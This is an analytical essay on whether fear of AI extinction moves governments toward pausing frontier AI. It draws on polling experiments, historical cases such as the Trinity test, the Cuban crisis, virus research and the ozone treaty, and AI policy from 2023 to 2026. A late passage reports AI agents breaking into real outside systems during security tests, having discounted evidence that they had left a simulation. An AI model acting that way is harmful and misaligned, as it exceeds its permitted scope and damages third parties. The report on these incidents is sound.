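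In their survey of local officials, Hatz and colleagues randomly assigned some officials to think about children born in their community who might still be alive in 2100, then asked everyone about AI's overall effect by that year. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to the answers. Because it gave officials no new information about AI, the result mainly shows that a brief reminder of the distant future isn't enough to change their expectations.

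Campaigners also want to know what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and did poorly in every demographic group.

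The paper offers several explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't examine these explanations, and it measured only which messages people preferred. One theme would still have come last if all 18 had persuaded thousands of people to sign a petition. The result is a reason to doubt that fear of extinction is the best way to mobilise the public, but it isn't evidence that such fear has no effect.

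Worry about jobs might not lead to a pause, because a government could respond with retraining or unemployment benefits and leave frontier development alone. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected that concern with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a randomised pilot in which 42 members of a LessWrong channel estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI during the next 100 years. About half first read a scenario that made them the American president. In it, China's AI had begun improving itself rapidly, China was about to give it control of military systems, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

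| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The four differences together were just large enough to be statistically significant, but with about 21 people in each group, they could easily disappear in a larger study. The participants were also forecasting whether a pause would happen, not saying whether they wanted one. A person may think a crisis makes a treaty more likely because it would frighten other people.

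Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike. That is only about eight people, and they were not officials, but the result fits the earlier argument that fear of a rival's AI can make a government more willing to attack the rival's project. A study that measured only support for a treaty would not detect this response.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a treatment that raised their p(doom) and then measured their support for a pause. Together with the surveys, they make it plausible that fear increases support, but the size of the effect is unknown, especially among the people who would decide whether to pause.

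### When public opinion matters to governments

Large majorities can support action on AI without putting much pressure on anyone to act. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that roughly 60% of people in various polls say they are worried about losing control of AI, and that this figure has held steady.

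The same people tend to care more about other issues. Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience, and low salience can keep majority support from affecting policy.

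A leader can lose votes by pausing even if most voters favour a pause. Suppose 60% of voters favour one and 40% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a leader who pauses gains 1.2% of the electorate and loses 2%. Workers and investors who depend on AI companies could easily care more about a pause than the average supporter does.

Events may draw more public attention to AI risk than expert warnings do. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and other public warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. This timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the searches, but it fits the idea that people respond to examples they can picture. The figures predate the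 AI security incidents of summer 2026, so attention may have risen since.

When few people care strongly about an issue, politicians and organised interests have more freedom to settle it among themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this to favour AI companies. They point to new political funds that aim to elect American legislators who will avoid regulating AI. But they argue that campaigns can overcome such opposition, noting that researchers credit nearly 300 American interest groups with changing policy since 1945. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups tried and failed.

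Research is mixed on whether governments follow public opinion. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the government later did. Once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, the average citizen's view had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. The two groups could well disagree about a pause, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that wealthier people were more optimistic about AI.

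Politicians also influence public opinion. On issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt the views of politicians they already support, according to research that Hatz and colleagues cite. A president who came to fear AI could therefore create some of the public support a pause would need, and one who dismissed the danger could weaken existing support.

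## What governments did about earlier catastrophic risks

Leaders have sometimes had to decide what to do about a real danger, rather than one imagined for a poll. Historians know a fair amount about four such decisions, which concerned the first atomic bomb, the Cuban missile crisis, research on dangerous viruses, and the ozone layer.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met in Berkeley to study the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would have been "better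 to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. If the loss is always larger, the reaction dies out. Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theorists, did an early calculation and found ignition extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues set out a more careful calculation in a secret 1946 report. Where they lacked data, they made assumptions that overstated the danger, and they still found that the losses exceeded the gains.

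*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, so physicists could not call igniting the atmosphere impossible. Measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than a 1946 report on the risk had assumed.

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit on the risk. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus gives that figure, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, a ninth of that. If three in a million was Compton's break-even probability, he thought the end of the world would be about 330,000 times as bad as having the bomb would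 be good.

Compton may never have set such a limit. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations.

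Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that three in a million was "a figure almost out of the air". He believed that Enrico Fermi, the Manhattan Project's leading experimental physicist, put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at about 10% because the calculations might have missed something. Before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether this would happen, which Hans Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. The case for a negligible risk looks stronger because other physicists could check the calculations behind it, but Ellsberg's point about missing effects is fair.

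Ord gives an example of such an error. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tonnes of TNT. It released about three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A limit of three in a million is hard to meet if calculations can fail like this. If there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition when there is one, the possible mistake alone adds a risk of ten in a million.

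A handful of scientists judged the danger in wartime secrecy, without outside review. Ellsberg found no evidence that they took the question to civilian leaders. Robert Serber, who was at the Berkeley meeting, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* that the worry got into a document sent to Washington, where people kept asking about it. But his account does not suggest that a president ever weighed the risk.

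Stopping would have left Germany free to build the bomb first, and the Americans had no reliable way to check on the German programme. But if Teller had been right to fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, stopping alone would not have protected anyone, because a German test would have been just as deadly. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered, and British intelligence had concluded months earlier that it had no bomb programme. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he heard of that conclusion. The others continued even though the German threat that had justified the work was gone, but by then most of them also thought igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

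In Germany, Hitler did hear about a similar danger. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear chain reaction would stop. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but sometimes joked about it. Ellsberg thinks this was a factor in Germany's decision not to pursue the bomb. Ball disagrees, and says German scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. Even if Ellsberg is right, Hitler gave up little, because the bomb would have arrived too late.

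The physicists could answer Teller's question with a calculation based on forces they understood well. People studying AI today have no comparable calculation for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

### The odds of war over Cuba

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after several days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

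In his 1965 biography of Kennedy, the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy, after the Cuban missile crisis, put the odds of the Soviet Union going "all the way to war" at "somewhere between one out of three and even". People often misreport this. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gives the figure as the odds of nuclear war, and Harvard Gazette (2007) credits the same range to historians judging in hindsight.

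Kennedy's advisers disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman (2022) records that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said the group had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. The two men had sat in the same meetings and seen much of the same intelligence.

Kennedy accepted a one-in-three chance of war because he thought doing nothing was dangerous too, not because he thought the prize was worth it. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes him on the first day of the crisis saying that he had publicly ruled out missiles in Cuba a month earlier, and that if the Soviets went ahead and "we do nothing, then I think our risks increase". His generals also wanted to reduce the danger but reached the opposite conclusion about how. According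 to Time, one of them, Earle Wheeler, told him that full military action was the "lowest risk course of action".

Wheeler was probably wrong, because Soviet forces in Cuba had nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion, and field commanders had permission to fire them without further orders from Moscow. Nobody in the room knew this. Soviet veterans revealed it after the Cold War, according to the Harvard Gazette. Even if a high p(doom) leads a government to look for the safest option, the result depends on which option it thinks is safest. A president convinced that a rival's AI project is the main danger could reason much as Wheeler did.

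Kennedy tried to limit the risks he was taking. According to The New York Review of Books, he feared that an officer might start a war by mistake, so he ordered changes to the missiles to ensure that only the White House could order them fired. The historian Michael Dobbs, interviewed for WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008), thinks that by the end both leaders were trying to escape the crisis and that the real danger came from chance events.

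Kennedy also accepted some danger after the worst of the Cuban missile crisis had passed. Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* describes a meeting on 17 November at which the head of the CIA told Kennedy that at least four kinds of short-range Soviet missile were still in Cuba. Kennedy lifted the blockade three days later, after Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet bombers from the island.

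### What changed after the crisis

In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between their leaders had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. The hotline cost little and gave neither side a military advantage, so neither had much to lose if the other stopped using it.

Before agreeing to a test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried an informal pause, halting nuclear tests in late 1958. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy complained that the Soviets had secretly prepared for the tests and said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

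The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, did not provide for inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions with its own aircraft and instruments. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore covered tests that governments could check from a distance, and AI training runs are much harder to check that way.

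Both countries also gave up little by accepting the treaty, because they could continue to develop weapons by testing underground. Kennedy promised the Senate a vigorous programme of underground tests before it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and he told the public that the treaty "will not reduce our need for arms". The United States carried out more than 700 further tests.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy thought war might be as likely as not. He and Khrushchev, who had been through the same crisis, made easy and visible concessions but continued the arms race. Bernstein estimates that in October 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. According to the US government, its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Independent estimates put the Soviet stockpile at around 40,000 by the mid-1980s.

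Even those concessions may have been only partly due to the crisis. Test ban talks had begun in the 1950s, and much of the public pressure for a treaty came from fear of radioactive fallout rather than war.

Both governments could also keep their arsenals and avoid catastrophe as long as nobody used them. A government can't make that compromise if it shares the fear Hunter Ash described, that building a superintelligence is the same as using it.

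### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and the United States revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. More than half of the people known to have caught the natural virus had died. Supporters of the work said it would help scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

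The researchers stopped voluntarily for about a year from January 2012. The American government acted in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers elsewhere had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In *Doing Diligence to Assess the Risks and Benefits of Life Sciences Gain-of-Function Research* (2014), the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible.

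Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. The public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplied by the likely death toll, that came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, replied in 2015 that such work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The government had paused without waiting for experts to agree.

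The American government gave up little by pausing the research. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, later let ten of them continue. Foreign laboratories could carry on, but they were likely to gain at most scientific prestige and perhaps a better vaccine. Compliance was easy to check because the government already knew which projects it funded, though it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

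Funding resumed in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of each risky proposal, similar to licensing. By then, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific had produced a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, but it mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not establish how likely a pandemic was. So officials seem to have ended the pause because they had a procedure they could defend, not because they had become much less worried.

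The US government stopped funding gain-of-function research again in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order ended federal support for what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries where the government considered oversight poor. It also suspended funding for such research in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

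The order gives no probability of a pandemic. A White House fact sheet published with it referred to research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. Many members of the administration believed the pandemic had started in a laboratory there, although scientists and intelligence agencies were divided. In both 2014 and 2025, the government acted after an event had given people a vivid example of what could go wrong. By 2025, hostility to China and to the health agencies also made restrictions politically attractive.

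A government can stop this kind of research by withholding grants. But private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government would have to order them to give up a large and profitable business. A rival state that continued might also gain far more than prestige.

### How the Reagan administration came to back an ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause skin cancer and damage crops. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

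The Reagan administration, which had to respond to ozone depletion, disliked regulation. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes how the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency argued for deep cuts in CFCs while officials at the Interior Department, the budget office and elsewhere tried to weaken the American position. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, though he disputed that account.

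Benedick says an analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers made a crucial difference. The economists concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, even using industry's cost estimates. The EPA had estimated that without controls, CFCs would cause more than 3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. In June 1987, Reagan sided with the supporters of a strong treaty. He had recently had skin cancers removed from his nose, which may have made the danger easier to imagine, but no document shows that this affected his decision.

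In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett used EPA figures to compare what the United States could expect from a treaty and from acting alone:

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

These figures, in 1985 dollars, explain why scientific doubt mattered so little. If CFCs were harmless, the cuts would have brought no benefit. But the treaty's expected benefits exceeded its costs as long as the chance that CFCs were harmful was above 0.6% (21 ÷ 3,575), so even an official who was deeply sceptical of the science could have supported it. For unilateral cuts, the threshold was 1.5%.

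The danger to Americans was therefore well above both the cooperation threshold and the unilateral threshold. The United States would have preferred to cut CFCs even if no other country did, although other countries' cuts more than doubled its benefits. American companies also wanted a treaty, because environmental groups were suing the EPA to make it regulate CFCs and the companies did not want to face strict rules at home while foreign competitors faced none.

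Substitutes kept down the cost of restricting CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980 because it saw no market for more expensive chemicals. In 1986, it said that alternatives could be ready in about five years if regulation created demand for them. The prospect of regulation thus helped lower its cost, and officials estimating that cost in 1980 might have found it much higher.

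Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty committed members to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so a country that stayed out could not easily profit by supplying everyone else. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made production fairly easy to monitor. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. Later agreements replaced the cut with a complete phase-out as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

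A country that kept using CFCs got cheaper refrigerators but no decisive advantage, military or otherwise, over its rivals. The closest thing to a substitute for frontier AI would be narrower systems that provided most of the same benefits with much less danger, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence for the power it would bring.

### Did probability or cost matter more?

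In this comparison, the Cold War takes up two rows because the superpowers accepted some limits and rejected others:

| Decision | Estimated danger | Cost of restraint | Could a rival exploit it? | Could others check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the first atomic bomb | Near zero to most of the physicists; 10% to Fermi, according to Ellsberg | Very high while Germany might get the bomb | Yes, unless the fear was correct | No | The test went ahead |
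| Banning nuclear tests above ground | War in 1962: one in three to even (Kennedy), 1% (Bundy) | Low | Only slightly | Yes | Treaty in 1963 |
| Limiting nuclear arsenals | The same | High | Yes | Only partly | Arsenals grew |
| Pausing risky virus research | 0.1% a year per laboratory to almost zero | Low | Only slightly | Yes, for federal grants | Funding paused in 2014 and 2025 |
| Cutting CFCs | Millions of deaths, with some scientific doubt | Low, and falling | Only slightly | Mostly | Treaty in 1987 |

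Perceived probability poorly predicts whether governments acted. Kennedy gave the highest estimate of any leader, yet the arms race continued. Estimates for virus research were among the lowest and most disputed, yet the government stopped funding it. How much governments had to lose from restraint predicts their choices much better, since they accepted limits only when they had little to lose.

The Cold War offers the best evidence that governments' willingness to limit a dangerous technology depends on more than how dangerous they think it is. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet leaders agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which required them to give up little and did not limit the build-up of weapons. The same leaders, with the same memory of the crisis, made both decisions, so a higher estimate of the danger can hardly explain why they restricted testing but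 let the build-up continue.

This is consistent with expected-utility reasoning, which can justify a precaution that requires little sacrifice even when the risk is small. Kennedy might also have thought, as many strategists did, that a smaller American arsenal would make war more likely. In that case, he would have had no reason to disarm alone, even if he thought the danger was very high.

Cost does not explain the timing, however. Pausing virus research would have cost about as much in 2011 as in 2014, but the government acted only after the laboratory accidents. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the cost had barely changed, and imposed another after Covid-19. The discovery of the ozone hole also helped to revive a debate that had gone on for more than ten years. Governments seem to have acted when they became alarmed, and the cost of restraint seems to have determined how far they were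 willing to go. This suggests that governments might respond quickly to a frightening AI accident but stop well short of a pause.

That pattern could easily result from the choice of cases. These four are famous and well documented, and a different set, including dangers that governments quietly ignored, might show the opposite. No set can include a case in which humanity died out. The estimates are also hard to compare, since some are chances of extinction, others are chances of war or of a pandemic in a single year, and Kennedy's became public only after his death.

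The costs of restraint are no more certain than the probabilities. A low cost can't explain why a government accepted restraint if the only evidence of the low cost is that the government accepted it. The EPA estimated the cost of cutting CFCs before most of the cuts took place, but the other cases have no equally good estimate from the time.

Restrictions that required governments to give up little also tended to be easy to verify and to leave rivals little to gain. The test ban, the funding pauses and the ozone treaty had all three features, while limits on nuclear arsenals had none. Four cases can't show which feature mattered most. A government considering a pause in frontier AI would need to know this, because better inspections might make a pause easier to verify without changing the value of winning the race.

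## What governments did when warned about AI, 2023 to 2026

Roussel and colleagues call fear of losing control of AI "a concrete driver of state policy" and point to the measures governments took after the warnings of 2023. Those measures are evidence about a pause only if leaders became more afraid before they acted, and if they restrained frontier development rather than only studying it.

### Warnings and summits in 2023 and 2024

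Two months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and two days later Britain opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

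Shortly before the summit, at least one leader, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, publicly accepted that the danger might be real. He said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Biden's worries were more varied. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given him more to worry about. Reed's account is consistent with the idea that people fear what they can picture, but it doesn't show how likely Biden thought a catastrophe was.

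Neither the American nor the British government restrained frontier development. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave officials no power to stop a training run. At the Bletchley summit in Britain that year, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised research and further meetings. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, which tested new models with the companies' cooperation.

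The warnings probably led governments to study the danger. A government maximising expected utility might do the same even if the risk were far too low to justify a pause, because research costs little and might change the decision. Sunak's speech shows that a leader can take loss of control seriously but support little restraint because he thinks it unlikely or distant.

California came closer to restraining frontier development. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law.

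Roussel and colleagues' argument is also circular. They cite government actions as a sign that leaders perceive a greater danger, then conclude that this perception is driving government action. Avoiding this circularity would require an independent measure of what leaders believed, which doesn't exist for most of these governments.

### The turn towards acceleration in 2025

The last government measure that Roussel and colleagues list is a May 2024 agreement among several countries to link their safety institutes in a network. By May 2026, the date of their paper, American policy had moved sharply in the opposite direction.

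On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, the White House published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

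Under a new president, the government placed more value on speed, although no evidence had appeared that made AI look much safer. Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he was worried about AI and had read a well-known scenario in which it escapes human control. But when asked about a pause, he wondered what would happen if China didn't pause too.

Biden and Trump differed less on AI than they appeared to, since both studied its dangers while helping companies build it. Biden's administration was the more worried of the two, but in his last week in office he ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres. Trump's plan called for research into controlling AI and for tests of whether frontier models threatened national security.

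In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again, with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No government adopted the proposal, although polls suggested most Americans agreed with it.

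### What changed in the summer of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes came from laboratory tests. That summer, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

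Like the laboratory accidents that came before the 2014 pause in virus research, these incidents killed nobody but gave people real events to cite. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because a model that ignores signs that it has left a test shows poor judgement and insufficient control, which falls short of trying to take power.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

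The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which a government could grant without slowing anything. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the reasoning in the stag hunt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

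Amodei went further in September. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, he said he had been convinced by the industry's progress towards AI that improves itself and by the Hugging Face break-in. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would help researchers make it safe. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and asked companies in democracies to agree on safety standards that could later form the basis of wider international agreements.

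Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, and Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Hassabis thought the direction was right but parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent evaluators but also wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities".

The companies did hold some work back. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release. OpenAI released a later model in November.

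Amodei is the clearest case of someone with power over frontier development naming the evidence that changed his mind and then calling for less speed. His case supports a link between fear and restraint, but he runs a company, not a government, and he wanted only a slowdown. His legislative proposals in November included a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he rejected a general pause in the same essay.

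### Trump's answer

Trump at first dismissed the risk. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried that the United States might not win the AI race, although he put its lead over China at about a year. Four days later he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

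Trump said he wasn't frightened, so his refusal to slow down is weak evidence about whether frightened leaders pause. It does show that a leader can hear many warnings without accepting them. That same week, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, and Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

Over the next two months, his tone changed more than his policy did. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), the post suggested that he still opposed guardrails, although taken literally it would describe a pause. In October he set up a task force on what his administration calls "super intelligence", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind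 guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) attributes his objection to a fear that regulation would hamper innovation.

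Trump's p(doom) may have risen during these weeks. A leader whose estimate went from almost nothing to 2% might well stop saying "hoax", appoint a task force and still be far below any threshold for a pause. But he never gave a number, and he might equally have been responding to the midterm elections on 3 November, to his intelligence officials, or to the chief executives who dined at the White House during the Chinese president's visit.

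His estimate of the American lead also weakens his argument about China. In Gan's simulation, a leader six months ahead could pause alone for about 12 months before its rival caught up. By that result, a president who believes the lead is a year, which he said people consider "a lot", could pause briefly and stay ahead. To reject a short pause because of China, he would have to care how large the lead is as well as whether it exists, or doubt that the pause would end on time.

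In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. As Reason noted in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The two sponsors show that politicians who think AI threatens humanity may support a pause, although they, unlike a president, don't have to answer for what China does next.

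### Britain and the European Union

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

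Of the heads of government discussed here, Burnham sounds most like the frightened leader in Pichai's prediction, but he has not proposed a pause. Britain's limited leverage may explain this as well as his beliefs do. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company could move work to California if Britain alone told it to stop. Britain also can't count on seeing the newest systems. White notes that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute for testing.

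Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market, but it can't stop anyone from training that model elsewhere.

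Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so it gives up less than the United States by regulating them. Even so, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay other parts of the AI Act, after companies and several governments complained that the law made Europe less competitive. In September 2026, with Trump and Xi about to meet, the Commission called for global rules.

### What China has said, and what it has agreed to

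Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking about AI, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. That September, a Chinese standards committee included loss of human control in a revised framework for AI safety. A year later, President Xi Jinping said at the White House that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, according to the official account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

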